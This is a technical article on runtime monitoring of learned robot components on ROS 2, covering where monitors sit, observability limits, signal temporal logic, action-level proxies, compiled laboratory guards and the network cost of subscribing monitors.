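# Runtime monitoring and observability of learned components in robots

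## How robots with learned parts are built, and what a monitor does

In runtime monitoring, software called a monitor observes a system while it operates and checks whether the system is behaving acceptably. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to complex software that had too many possible states to check exhaustively in advance. Engineers wrote a rule, such as "the doors never open while the lift is moving", and a monitor checked each run against it.

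Monitoring robots has become harder because a growing share of their software consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One neural network finds objects in the camera image, and in newer robots another moves the arm. Nobody can fully check these networks before use, so they also have to be checked while the robot is running. How much a monitor can do depends on how the robot's parts fit together and which signals leave the part that computes them.

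### One pick, from camera image to motor command

A warehouse robot might have a wheeled base, one arm, a gripper, a camera on a mast and another at the wrist. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such robots into perception, planning, navigation and manipulation. On this robot, an object detector finds boxes in the images, navigation software drives the base, and a motion planner computes collision-free paths for the arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the grasp. It is a neural network, built on a model trained on images and text, that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The detector and the VLA are learned, while the navigation software and the motion planner are conventional programs.

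The robot in this example is invented, but its parts are used in real robots. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a supermarket-stocking robot that combines a standard navigation package with detectors tuned to individual products and conventional arm control. In *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data*, Oishi and Ito (2026) used a VLA to control a 1/14-scale forklift and ran 72 trials on real hardware.

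Both machines use the Robot Operating System (ROS) to connect their programs. Despite its name, the current version, ROS 2, is a set of libraries and tools, not an operating system. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for professional robot software.

Suppose a task program receives an order for the blue box on shelf 14. In ROS 2, each such program is a node. The task node sends the navigation node the goal "drive to shelf 14" as an action, a long-running request that returns feedback along the way and a result at the end. Meanwhile, the camera node publishes images on a topic, a named stream of messages to which any number of nodes can subscribe. The detector node subscribes to this topic. For each image, it publishes a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score, on its own topic.

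At the shelf, the task node calls a service (a request with a reply) to get a path from the motion planner that ends with the gripper just in front of the blue box. After the arm follows the path, the policy takes over. A policy is the component that turns observations and an instruction into robot actions. In this robot, the policy is the VLA. It receives both camera images, the arm's joint angles and the words "pick up the blue box", and it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions computed at once. A controller node works through the chunk one command at a time and drives the motors.

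The middleware is the layer beneath the nodes that delivers their messages. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Operating System 2*, explain that ROS 2 builds on the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an open communication standard, but keeps an abstraction layer above it so that users can swap the middleware. The ROS 2 documentation's release page for the May 2026 version, *Lyrical Luth*, lists a DDS implementation as the default and gives Zenoh, which is not DDS, the same top level of support. The designer of a monitor that taps the middleware directly therefore cannot assume that the robot uses DDS.

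The timing of action chunks matters for monitoring them. Oishi and Ito's forklift takes a new command every 20 milliseconds, which is faster than the VLA can compute. Their system starts a new inference (one run of the network) every *t* milliseconds, where *t* is the longest an inference can take. Each inference produces a chunk of commands covering the 2*t* milliseconds after its input image. When the chunk is ready, the first half of that period has passed, so the controller skips those commands and executes the rest while the next inference runs.

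If *t* is 200 milliseconds, for example, a chunk holds 20 commands. The controller discards ten, and the ten that reach the motors are based on an image between 200 and 400 milliseconds old. If a worker's hand enters the shelf just after the camera takes that image, almost 400 milliseconds pass before any command from the policy can account for the hand.

The network may not run on the robot. Pohland and colleagues found that the full set of models for a mobile manipulator did not fit on an onboard computer with 32 GB of memory. When the models ran on a server instead, a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay lowered manipulation accuracy by more than 10%. The warehouse robot's VLA could likewise run on a server across the building, with images and chunks sent over a wireless link.

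### Why learned components need watching

An engineer can write down what the navigation software must do, for instance that the base must never come within 30 centimetres of an obstacle. The detector has no comparable specification, because nobody can state in terms of pixel values what makes part of an image a blue box. That is why engineers trained a network on examples. The VLA likewise learned to grasp from demonstrations, and no document defines a correct grasp for every box and shelf.

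Engineers commonly check a robot's software by testing it on the real machine or in simulation. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judged these methods insufficient on their own and argued for mathematical verification as well. Such verification has proved hard to apply to networks as large as today's. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that compute every state a robot could reach have mostly succeeded in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many of the tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks, while current policies rely on transformers and diffusion models. Runtime monitoring scales to such policies because it checks only the current run rather than every possible run.

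In the laboratory, engineers measure a detector against images that people have labelled. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) stress in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that these labels are missing during deployment. When a detector in a warehouse outputs "blue box, 0.94", there is nothing to compare it against. The laboratory score is a weak substitute, because the test images usually come from the same distribution as the training images and the warehouse may differ from both. The confidence score of 0.94 is no more reliable, since networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar data.

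Some evidence of whether a prediction was correct becomes available only after the robot has acted on it. For example, a sensor in the gripper will show that the fingers have closed on nothing, but by then the arm has moved. To warn in time, a monitor needs a substitute for the missing labels, such as a second sensor or the previous image.

Policies are also hard to monitor because neither varied nor steady output proves that they are working properly. Many sample their actions at random from several workable options, so two consecutive action chunks can differ widely when nothing is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes that a policy with constant outputs can leave the robot stalled or drifting off course. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) still describe generalist robot policies as brittle during execution. Their monitor tries to predict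 the outcome of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

### Where a monitor can sit

If the VLA reaches for the white box next to the blue one, the monitor's position in the system determines whether it can catch the error.

The easiest place to add a monitor is on the network. A new node can subscribe to the detector's topic and to the topic carrying the action chunks, and Macenski and colleagues point out that this requires no change to the existing programs. The monitor can then compare the position of the blue box with the direction in which the arm is heading. However, it receives only copies of the messages, so it can't stop the originals from reaching the controller. And if the detector has mistaken the white box for the blue one, the two topics will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

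A monitor placed between the VLA and the controller receives each chunk and either forwards it or holds it back. However, every command must wait for the check, and if the monitor crashes, the policy's commands no longer reach the arm.

Code inside the VLA's own process can read data that the VLA never publishes, especially its activations, the internal values the network computes while processing an input. Adding that code requires access to the program, which a supplier may refuse, and a fault in the added code can crash the policy. ROS 2 lets several nodes share one process to save resources or reduce delay, but a monitor node that shares the VLA's process still receives only messages unless someone writes code to expose the unpublished data.

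A monitor can also sit outside the robot, for example on a computer connected to a camera in the warehouse ceiling. Dirt on the robot's lens does not affect this monitor, and it keeps working when the robot's computer fails. However, it has no information about which box the customer ordered unless another system sends it the order.

Wherever it sits in the system, a monitor can work online, checking the robot during the run, or offline, checking a recording afterwards. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) describes offline checking as less intrusive, since the running system only has to log events. It distinguishes this from asynchronous online monitoring, in which the monitor runs alongside the system without making it wait. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) notes that if events arrive faster than an online monitor can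 analyse them, they pile up until memory runs out. If a camera produces 30 images a second and the monitor needs a tenth of a second to check each one, the backlog grows by 20 images every second, and the engineer has to drop images or find a faster check.

The last choice is what happens after a bad verdict. A monitor can simply report it, by raising an alarm or writing a log entry. It can also enforce, which means blocking, replacing or cancelling whatever received the bad verdict, for example by switching the robot to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping. Only an online monitor can enforce, because an offline one reaches its verdict after the robot has acted. The taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) makes the same distinction between passive and active reactions. It also names two ways even a passive monitor interferes with the system, through the code that extracts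 the signals and through the way engineers deploy the monitor.

### When two internal states look the same from outside

Observability is the degree to which an observer can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. A small example shows what happens when it is lacking. Suppose training could have left the warehouse robot's VLA in either of two internal states. In state *p* the network has picked up the intended rule and reaches for the blue box. In state *q* it has picked up a shortcut, because the blue box stood on the left in most of the demonstrations, and it reaches for whatever is on the left. Let *g*(*s*, *x*) be the output in state *s* on shelf layout *x*:

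| Internal state | Blue box on the left (*x* = L) | Blue box on the right (*x* = R) |
|---|---|---|
| *p*: reach for the blue box | reach left | reach right |
| *q*: reach for the left-hand box | reach left | reach left |

An output monitor is a function *m* that assigns a verdict, "fine" or "alarm", to a sequence of outputs. If the blue box is on the left in each of *n* picks, both states produce the same sequence, "reach left" repeated *n* times, so *m* must return the same verdict for both. This is true for every *m* and *n*, so a better algorithm or more picks with the box on the left would not help.

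*g*(*p*, R) and *g*(*q*, R) differ, so the monitor can separate *p* from *q* the first time the blue box is on the right, if it also knows the layout. It needs the layout because "reach left" is correct on one shelf and wrong on the other. A shelf with the blue box on the right may not come up for many picks. If nine shelves in ten have the blue box on the left, independently of one another, the chance that ten picks in a row reveal no difference is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. A monitor inside the process might separate *p* from *q* at once, if the activations differ in a way it can read.

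Written specifications do not get round the problem. In the formal models that Manganaris and colleagues describe, a labelling function maps each state to the simple statements that are true in it ("the agent is in the storage room"), and a monitor evaluates its formula over the sequence of labels. Two states with the same labels are one state as far as any formula is concerned. (Monitorability is a different matter: it asks whether a finite observation can ever settle that a property holds or is violated.)

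Oishi and Ito had the same difficulty with their policy's inputs. The VLA has no memory and uses only the current images. Inside the truck, the view hardly changes while the forklift moves back and forth to pick up the pallet, so it is hard to choose the right action from the images. They solved this by also using the measured fork height. Once it passes a threshold, the system switches the instruction from picking up the pallet to finding the drop-off zone.

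The model also outputs a label for its current subtask, such as "pickup". A monitor could use this label, but a correct label does not guarantee a correct action. The label does not feed into the actions, because separate branches of the network produce the two from shared internal representations.

### How surveys have grouped the monitors

In a 2021 survey, Rahman and colleagues sorted perception monitors into three groups. Some rely on past experience, typically through a second network trained on cases where the perception network succeeded or failed. Others check for inconsistencies, such as an object that the left camera's detector reports and the right camera's misses. The rest estimate how uncertain the network is or how unfamiliar the input is to it. The survey also classified monitors by whether they use the perception system's input, activations or output.

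The second ordering lasted. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) group monitors mainly by whether they check inputs, internal representations or outputs. They include only external monitors, which leave the watched network unmodified. They judge that input checks catch obvious anomalies but miss subtler ones, activation checks reveal more but often need heavy computation, and output checks are simple but suffer because the network tends to be confident even when it is wrong. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

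The survey's stated scope excludes methods that need training-time data, but the survey includes monitors that compare activations with ranges recorded during training. Its evidence also applies only indirectly to working robots, because nine of the sixteen methods in its table were tested at least partly on image classification, and none monitors a component that outputs actions.

The 2026 survey by Manganaris and colleagues also covers policies, and it groups monitors by how they define an error. Explicit specifications define errors with a logical formula, while implicit ones rely on labelled failures, unfamiliar states or the verdict of a vision-language model. Rahman and colleagues use "explicit" differently in their 2021 survey, for monitors trained on examples of success and failure. For example, a 2016 monitor by Daftry and colleagues learned to predict when a small drone's vision-based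 navigation would fail, which makes it explicit in the 2021 survey and implicit in the 2026 one.

An engineer monitoring the warehouse robot has to decide where to take the signal and what to compare it with, and each of the two orderings covers one of these decisions. Rahman and colleagues saw that sorting monitors one module at a time would not be enough, and they called for monitoring that covers the whole robot and how its modules interact over time. On a ROS 2 robot, modules interact mostly through messages.

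## Attaching a monitor to the messages between components

Engineers usually attach a monitor to a ROS 2 robot's messages either as a subscriber, which only receives copies, or as a proxy, by rerouting the messages through it on their way to the receiver.

### Subscribers and proxies

Suppose the warehouse robot's arm must never receive a command above a certain joint speed. To monitor this, an engineer writes a node that subscribes to the command topic by giving its name and message type. The middleware then delivers every command to both the controller and the monitor. A short function in the monitor compares each command's speed with the limit and publishes a warning on a separate topic if the speed is too high.

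*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014), an early proxy for robots, exploited a weakness in the first version of ROS, where a central program called the master told each subscriber the publisher's network address. ROSRV put its own program on the port where nodes expected the master and hid the real master behind a firewall. When a subscriber asked for a publisher's address, it got a monitor's address instead, and the nodes needed no changes.

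This approach was tried on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could be aimed at the vehicle itself. One monitor read the gun's tilt from the joint-state topic and dropped every trigger message while the gun was pointing at the vehicle. In a system of just over ten nodes, monitoring delayed messages by a few milliseconds.

ROS 2 has no master to replace. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *ROSMonitoring*, took a more portable approach and rerouted messages by renaming topics. In their example, a talker node publishes "hello" on the topic `chatter` and a listener node subscribes to it. The monitor gets between them as follows:

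1. The engineer writes a configuration file that names the topic, its message type and the node to reroute, and chooses whether the monitor should log messages or filter them.
2. A generator script turns this file into a monitor node written in Python. It also adds a line to the talker's launch file that renames its topic to `chatter_mon`, so the talker's messages no longer reach the listener.
3. The monitor subscribes to `chatter_mon`, converts each message to JSON (a plain-text data format) and sends it to the oracle, a separate program that holds the specification.
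4. The oracle checks the event and replies with a verdict.
5. If the verdict is good, the monitor publishes the message on `chatter`, and the listener receives it as usual. If the verdict is bad and the monitor is set to filter, the message goes no further. The monitor logs it in both cases.

Because the oracle is separate, engineers can switch to another specification language without changing the part that handles ROS. If they leave the rerouting lines out of the configuration file, the generator produces a plain subscriber, which Ferrando and colleagues suggest for proprietary code and for monitors that only need to log.

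If only the talker's topic is renamed, a second node that publishes directly on `chatter` bypasses the monitor. In a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, Ferrando and colleagues renamed the topic on the receiving side instead, because the movement commands came from a human rather than a ROS node. The monitor discarded any command to turn at a speed above 10 or drive straight at a speed above 15, limits they had chosen through testing to keep the rover from rolling over. On the warehouse robot, the controller's side is likewise the safer place for a proxy, because there it catches commands from the VLA and any other program that can move the arm.

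### From a requirement to a check

A monitor can check a speed limit from each message alone. Other requirements connect events at different times, such as "after an obstacle appears, the base stops within two seconds". Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "within two seconds" to ordinary logic.

Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Besides a yes or no, it gives a number called the robustness, which is positive if the robot satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For the condition "*x* is greater than *c*", the robustness is *x* − *c*. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that computes the robustness and connects to ROS.

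Take the rule "always keep 0.5 m away from people". If *d*(*t*) is the distance to the nearest person at time *t*, the robustness up to now is the smallest value of *d*(*t*) − 0.5 so far. With one invented reading per second, the calculation runs like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* (m) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| *d* − 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
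| Robustness so far | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Robustness over the last two readings | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.20 |

At two seconds the robot still obeys the rule, but with only 5 cm to spare, so a monitor could slow it down before the violation at three seconds. A yes-or-no check would give the same answer at two seconds as at the start. The robustness so far can never rise, which suits an accident record. The version with a limited window is more useful for deciding when the robot may resume normal speed.

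These values are only as accurate as the distances used to compute them. If *d* comes from a learned detector that misses a worker, the monitor computes the margin to the nearest detected person instead, which can look safe even when the missed worker is too close.

Online monitors have difficulty with rules about the future, because the distance at three seconds is still unknown at two seconds. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore recommend operators that refer to the past, such as "so far, always". Where a rule has a deadline, their tool delays the check until the end of the waiting period. For "if a request arrives, a grant follows within five seconds", it checks each request five seconds after it arrives.

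An if-then rule can hold only because its condition is never met. In one example, the rule that requests must be granted is satisfied with a robustness of +1 because no request ever arrives. That value measures how far the request signal was from counting as a request, not how the system would have responded to one. An extension of the logic separates inputs from outputs to expose such cases.

Engineers can easily get temporal formulas wrong, so Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, write requirements in restricted English and use three tools to turn them into a ROS 2 node. In their quadrotor example, if a motor draws too much current for 10 seconds while the wind speed is above a threshold, the current must fall back to its limit within another 10 seconds.

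The engineer types the requirement into FRET, a NASA tool with separate fields for parts such as the condition, the deadline and the required response. FRET translates the requirement into temporal logic that refers only to the past. A second tool, Ogma, rewrites the formula in Copilot, a language for monitors, and the Copilot compiler produces C code that always finishes in a predictable time. Ogma wraps this code in a ROS 2 node. The engineer gives Ogma a list showing, for instance, that the wind speed arrives on the topic `windspeed`.

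The finished monitor is a subscriber, so it only reports violations. In the 2022 version, the "10" in the condition counts time steps rather than seconds, and the node runs the check once for every message that arrives on any of its topics. If current and wind speed each arrive ten times a second, ten steps last half a second. Perez and colleagues list a fixed clock as future work.

The node publishes an empty message when it detects a violation and otherwise publishes nothing. A crashed monitor also publishes nothing, so other programs can't distinguish a crash from a healthy motor unless one of them checks that the monitor is still running.

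### Why a ROS 2 action needs its own monitor

The programmer treats the warehouse robot's drive to shelf 14 as a single action, but ROS 2 carries it over five channels. Three are services, which handle submitting the goal, requesting the result and requesting cancellation, because each of these needs a reply. The other two are topics, which stream progress reports and the status of current and recent goals.

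ROSMonitoring already had proxies for topics, and Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) added proxies for services in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*. An engineer could therefore attach five proxies to an action. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) explain in *ROSMonitoring in Action* that this is not enough, because several goals can be active at once and separate proxies do not connect the messages that belong to the same goal. If the navigation server replies "accepted", the proxy reports an acceptance without linking it to the request for shelf 14. When a progress report arrives later on another channel, the oracle can't match it to one of the accepted goals.

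ROS 2 gives each goal an identifier, and the extension uses it to group the messages that belong to the same goal. The engineer declares the action once, and the generator creates all five proxies. The monitor labels each event with the action's name, the step it belongs to (such as "goal request" or "feedback") and the goal's identifier. It labels each reply with the identifier from the matching request. The monitor adds a goal to its list of active goals once the server has accepted the goal and the oracle has approved that acceptance, and removes the goal after an approved result or a successful cancellation.

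The monitor needs this list to enforce anything. On an ordinary topic, a proxy can block a bad message by not forwarding it. If it did the same with a goal request, the client would wait forever for a reply. And once the server has accepted a goal, withholding the progress reports leaves the client uninformed while the robot keeps driving. The monitor has to send a cancellation request with the right identifier. The extension therefore has a different reaction for each step:

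| Message that violates the rule | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Goal request | Keeps it from the server and replies "not accepted" |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Cancels the goal and tells the client "not accepted" |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goals it mentions and withholds the message |
| Request for the result | Keeps it from the server and replies "status unknown"; the goal continues |
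| Result | Tells the client "aborted" |
| Cancellation request | Keeps it from the server and replies "rejected" |
| Reply to a cancellation request | Sends the cancellation again and tells the client "rejected" |

The earlier the monitor detects a violation, the more it can do about it. If it rejects the request, the robot never moves. If it rejects only the server's acceptance, the robot may already have started moving. If it rejects the result, it is too late to prevent the movement, and the client receives "aborted" even though the robot has completed it. Rules for cancellation requests need care, because a badly written one could block a request to stop.

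### Three rules for a robot that drives and grasps

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the extension in simulation on a Husky wheeled base with a Kinova arm and gripper. Nav2, the standard ROS 2 navigation package, drives the base, and MoveIt 2 plans the arm's movements. Neither has complete knowledge of what the other is doing, so neither can prevent the robot from driving with its arm stretched out. The monitor enforced three rules that combine information from both:

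- **P1:** always, if a navigation request arrives, the arm is in its "stowed" or its "carry" pose.
- **P2:** always, if an arm-movement request arrives, no navigation goal is active.
- **P3:** always, if a request to open the gripper arrives, no navigation goal is active.

The oracle computes the arm's pose from the joint angles. Navigation counts as active from when Nav2 accepts a goal until it reports that the goal has ended, so the oracle has to connect two messages on different channels.

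In the first scenario, a program asked the robot to move its stowed arm during a five-metre drive. Without the monitor, the arm moved while the robot was driving. When the monitor was attached, it rejected the request under P2 and the drive continued undisturbed. In the second, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open its gripper after two metres. It dropped the box without the monitor, but the gripper stayed closed when the monitor was attached.

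Both scenarios obeyed P1, so the experiments never tested whether the monitor would block a navigation request while the arm was out. The three rules also allow the robot to drive off while its arm is unfolding. This can happen if an arm movement begins while the robot is standing still and a navigation request arrives a few milliseconds later. P2 allows the arm movement because no navigation is active, and P1 then allows the drive because the arm has barely moved and still counts as stowed. Adding a condition to P1 that no arm movement is active would close this gap.

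P2 can also miss arm movements commanded by a learned policy. The rule covers movements that arrive as goals, but the warehouse robot's VLA publishes its action chunks on a topic, so the arm could move during a drive without an arm-movement request. An engineer would have to add that topic to the monitor's configuration and write a fourth rule that blocks chunks while navigation is active.

### What the checks cost in time

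To measure the delay, Paltrinieri and Ferrando replaced navigation with a trivial action. The client asks for the first *s* Fibonacci numbers, and the server reports the growing list as feedback and returns the finished list as the result. They varied *s* from 2 to 20, the number of client-server pairs from 1 to 20 and the number of goals per pair from 1 to 20. They ran each of the 7,600 combinations five times with the monitor and five times without it.

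Monitored runs took a median of 6.52 times as long as unmonitored runs, and half of the conditions fell between 5.58 and 7.74 times. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.877 seconds without the monitor and 8.766 seconds with it. With a single pair, the added time grew almost linearly with the number of goals, at about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for the plotted lengths.

The ratio is so high mainly because the actions are so short. In the largest condition, a goal takes about 2 milliseconds without the monitor and 22 with it. An extra 20 milliseconds would hardly affect a 30-second drive. However, the added time per action grows with the length of the list, because longer lists mean larger messages and more of them. Across all conditions, the median rose from 5.45 milliseconds for two numbers to 16.80 for twenty. A real drive also sends feedback until the robot reaches the shelf,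 which adds to the total but spreads it over the journey.

In other respects, the benchmark's conditions favor the monitor. Its oracle approved every event without evaluating a rule, so checking a real specification would take longer. The client also waited for each goal to finish before sending the next, so the benchmark did not measure the delay from queued events. On a working robot, navigation and arm goals can overlap, and their events would then queue because all of a monitor's proxies share one connection to the oracle and wait for each reply.

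Older results suggest that the overhead could be large. In 2020, Ferrando and colleagues tested monitors on topics in the first version of ROS, with ten nodes each publishing 500 messages a second. A single monitor for all ten topics made the system almost four times slower, while ten monitors, one per topic, added only about 9%. But a rule such as P2 needs events from both navigation and the arm, so an engineer can't simply split it between two independent monitors.

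### Guards compiled from laboratory rules

The monitors described so far check rules that an engineer has written for a robot. Laboratories already have safety rules, but these are written in manuals for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate such rules into checks that act as a proxy between a learned policy and the robot's controller.

One example is the rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The language model turns this rule into a form with six fields: the type of rule, the two substances, the actions it applies to (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response. A compiler matches the form to a ready-made check and rejects any form it can't match. While the robot works, the guard compares each proposed action with the contents of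 the containers and passes, modifies or blocks the action. The language model isn't used at this stage, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

Translation is the weak point. On rules from a type of source not seen in training, the best version of the model scored 79.4 out of 100 at identifying which actions a rule applies to, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 scripted unsafe situations. Guards compiled from human-checked forms caught 54 of them and missed the other 16 because LabGuard had no suitable type of check. Guards compiled from the model's forms caught 41.

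According to the paper's summary, LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The robots had compiled guards in both cases, but the 39.5% figure used the language model before it was trained for this task, and the 23.8% figure used the full translation system. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of better translation, not of having a guard.

The tests with a learned policy used ACT, which learns from demonstrations and outputs action chunks, in a simulated laboratory. The guard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps, and the success rate rose slightly or moderately on all 14 tasks. Some of the larger gains are uncertain. For example, success at heating a liquid rose from 33.3% to 46.7%, but results varied by more than 10 percentage points between repeated runs.

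The reported violations, between 0.2 and 0.6 per attempt, are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues took them from the guard's own log. If the guard failed to recognise a dangerous mixture, the log would not include it. The unguarded policy had no such log, so these figures can't show that the guard made the policy safer.

A separate pouring test does include the unguarded policy. The guard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. The main text describes the scoring as independent of the guard, but an appendix explains that the team replayed the recordings through a checker made of compiled monitors. The checker can therefore miss the same violations as the guard. The success rate is a sounder measure because it depends on whether the robot completed the task, although 40% is only 12 of 30 attempts. A filter with only fixed limits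 on the arm's speed, joint angles and workspace reached 30%, so most of the improvement did not require the laboratory rules.

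## Which messages reach the monitor, and how watching disturbs the robot

A monitor that subscribes to a topic receives its own copy of each message. The network can lose that copy but deliver the robot's, or the other way round. Sending the monitor's copy also takes bandwidth and computing time that the robot may need.

### How a subscriber gets its copy

DDS has no central directory of publishers, so programs have to find one another through a process known as discovery. Lee, Kang and Park (2025), in *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies*, describe its steps. Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner that publishes point clouds, each a large set of measured 3D points, on the topic `points`. The navigation software already subscribes to it. When an engineer starts a monitor for the same topic, the following happens:

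1. The monitor's process announces itself to the whole network, and the running processes reply.
2. The processes exchange lists of their publishers and subscribers. Each entry contains a topic, the delivery settings and a network address.
3. The middleware compares the scanner's entry with the monitor's. If the topic is the same and the settings are compatible, it connects the two.
4. The scanner's node now sends every point cloud twice, once to the navigation software and once to the monitor.

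Under the network standard that DDS implementations share, only subscribers connected in this way can receive data. In *ros2probe*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) conclude that a subscribing tool always disturbs the robot, however well it is written. They call this disturbance the probe effect, an older term for the change that observing a system causes in it.

If a publisher sends *f* messages of size *s* per second to each of *n* subscribers, the total network load is *n* × *s* × *f*, so each additional subscriber adds *s* × *f*. For point clouds of 2.72 megabytes sent at 20 per second, that is 2.72 × 8 × 20, or about 435 megabits per second (Mbps). A gigabit Ethernet link carries about 940 Mbps of usable data, so one extra subscriber takes up almost half of it.

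The formula assumes a separate transmission for each subscriber. The ROS 2 documentation page *Quality of Service settings* notes that the underlying protocol also allows multicast, where one transmission serves several receivers. The monitor's copy uses the link only if the monitor runs on a different computer from the publisher. Running the monitor on the scanner's computer would avoid this load, but the monitor would then also receive messages that get lost on the way to the navigation software.

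### What the extra copy costs

Yu and colleagues measured the effect with two laptops. One published messages, and the other ran both the subscriber and the observing tool. The heaviest workload imitated a self-driving vehicle with two laser scanners, four cameras and a depth camera, which together produced about 830 Mbps. Without the observing tool, the subscriber received every message under best-effort delivery, which sends each message only once.

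They then ran `ros2 topic hz`, the standard command for measuring how often messages arrive, on the front scanner's topic alone. The extra copy raised the load to about 1,270 Mbps, far more than the link could carry, and the subscriber lost 38.5% of its messages. When they recorded all topics with rosbag2, the standard recorder, the subscriber lost 75.5%. The table shows the subscriber's losses in this and some of the other conditions. "Reliable" delivery means the publisher resends missing messages.

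| Workload | Link and delivery | No observer | `ros2 topic hz` | rosbag2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle, 830 Mbps | Wired, best effort | 0% | 38.5% | 75.5% |
| Whole vehicle, 830 Mbps | Wired, reliable | 24.0% | 42.5% | 79.3% |
| One scanner, 435 Mbps | Wired, best effort | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One scanner, 435 Mbps | Wired, reliable | 0% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| One scanner, 435 Mbps | Wireless, best effort | 27.8% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
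| Depth images, 147 Mbps | Wireless, reliable | 1.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

On a wired link with capacity to spare, the extra copy doubled the traffic, but the subscriber lost no messages. Losses began when the link was nearly full. With reliable delivery they began at lower traffic, because acknowledgments and resent messages also use bandwidth. Wireless links fill up much sooner. If the warehouse robot sends its camera images to a VLA on a server, a monitor on the server that subscribes to the same images could make the VLA miss some of them.

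A subscribing tool also has to unpack every message. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small four-core computer, measuring the rate of 64-kilobyte messages arriving 500 times a second used about one full core.

Discovery traffic also grows, because the background program behind the `ros2` commands joins the network as a participant. With one other participant, it raised the number of discovery packets from 52 to 134. With five, it raised the number from 1,484 to 2,247. A few hundred extra packets hardly matter next to the scanner's point clouds, which need more than 36,000 packets a second, but the number grows quickly as a robot runs more processes.

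The two copies can also fail separately. When Yu and colleagues made the network drop 10% of packets at random, the subscriber missed 9.2% of messages and rosbag2 missed 11.1%. These totals are similar, but rosbag2 missed only 9% of the messages that the subscriber missed, which is roughly the 11% expected if the copies fail independently.

Suppose a link loses 10% of the arm commands sent to the robot's controller and, independently, 10% of the copies sent to a subscribing monitor that checks them. Of 1,000 commands, about 810 reach both the controller and the monitor, 90 reach only the monitor, and 10 reach neither. The remaining 90 reach only the controller, so the arm executes them unchecked.

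### Reading packets without subscribing

Yu and colleagues built ros2probe to observe messages without becoming a subscriber. Linux can give a program copies of all packets passing through a network interface, including the internal one that programs on the same computer use to communicate. Because ros2probe reads these copies and sends nothing, no publisher connects to it.

ros2probe always reads the discovery packets and uses them to build a list of nodes and topics, with an identifier for each publisher and subscriber. When a user asks for a topic, ros2probe puts the matching identifiers into a filter that runs inside the operating system's kernel. The filter ignores packets from other topics, so ros2probe spends no time on them. ros2probe then joins the pieces of large messages and checks message sequence numbers for gaps. If message 43 follows message 41, it records that 42 is missing.

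In the wired best-effort test of the whole vehicle, ros2probe caused no losses. Discovery traffic stayed within 0.5% of its normal level, and at 10% packet loss ros2probe identified every message the subscriber missed.

This last result covers only losses on the network, because the artificial losses occurred before the packets reached the receiving laptop, where ros2probe was running. If a message arrives but the receiving program discards it because its queue is full, ros2probe still counts it as delivered. With reliable delivery, ros2probe can make the opposite error, because the publisher may later resend a message that ros2probe has recorded as missing.

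### What passive capture cannot see

The largest gap in passive capture is shared memory, which lets programs on the same computer exchange messages without using a network interface. According to the ROS 2 tutorial *Examining network traffic*, Fast DDS, the default DDS implementation, uses shared memory whenever it can. If the warehouse robot's camera node and detector run on one computer, passive capture reveals that the image topic exists but doesn't record the images.

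For such topics, the tool starts a temporary subscriber and can no longer guarantee that it won't disturb the robot, its developers explain in the forum thread *Ros2probe*. The experiments above sent messages between two computers, so they don't show how much of the benefit remains on a robot with only one computer. Before choosing a monitor, an engineer using Fast DDS can run fastdds_transport_viz, presented in the forum post *New CLI tool*, to check which route each topic's messages take.

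Nodes in the same process can pass messages even more directly, without converting them into bytes. A subscriber outside the process forces the publisher to convert every message. *Ros2_pulse* reports that this raised the watched process's processor use by 52% in its own tests. The tool avoids the conversion by counting messages inside the process, each time a node publishes one or starts to handle one. It therefore shows whether the detector started to handle an image, which packet capture can't, but it doesn't record the image's contents.

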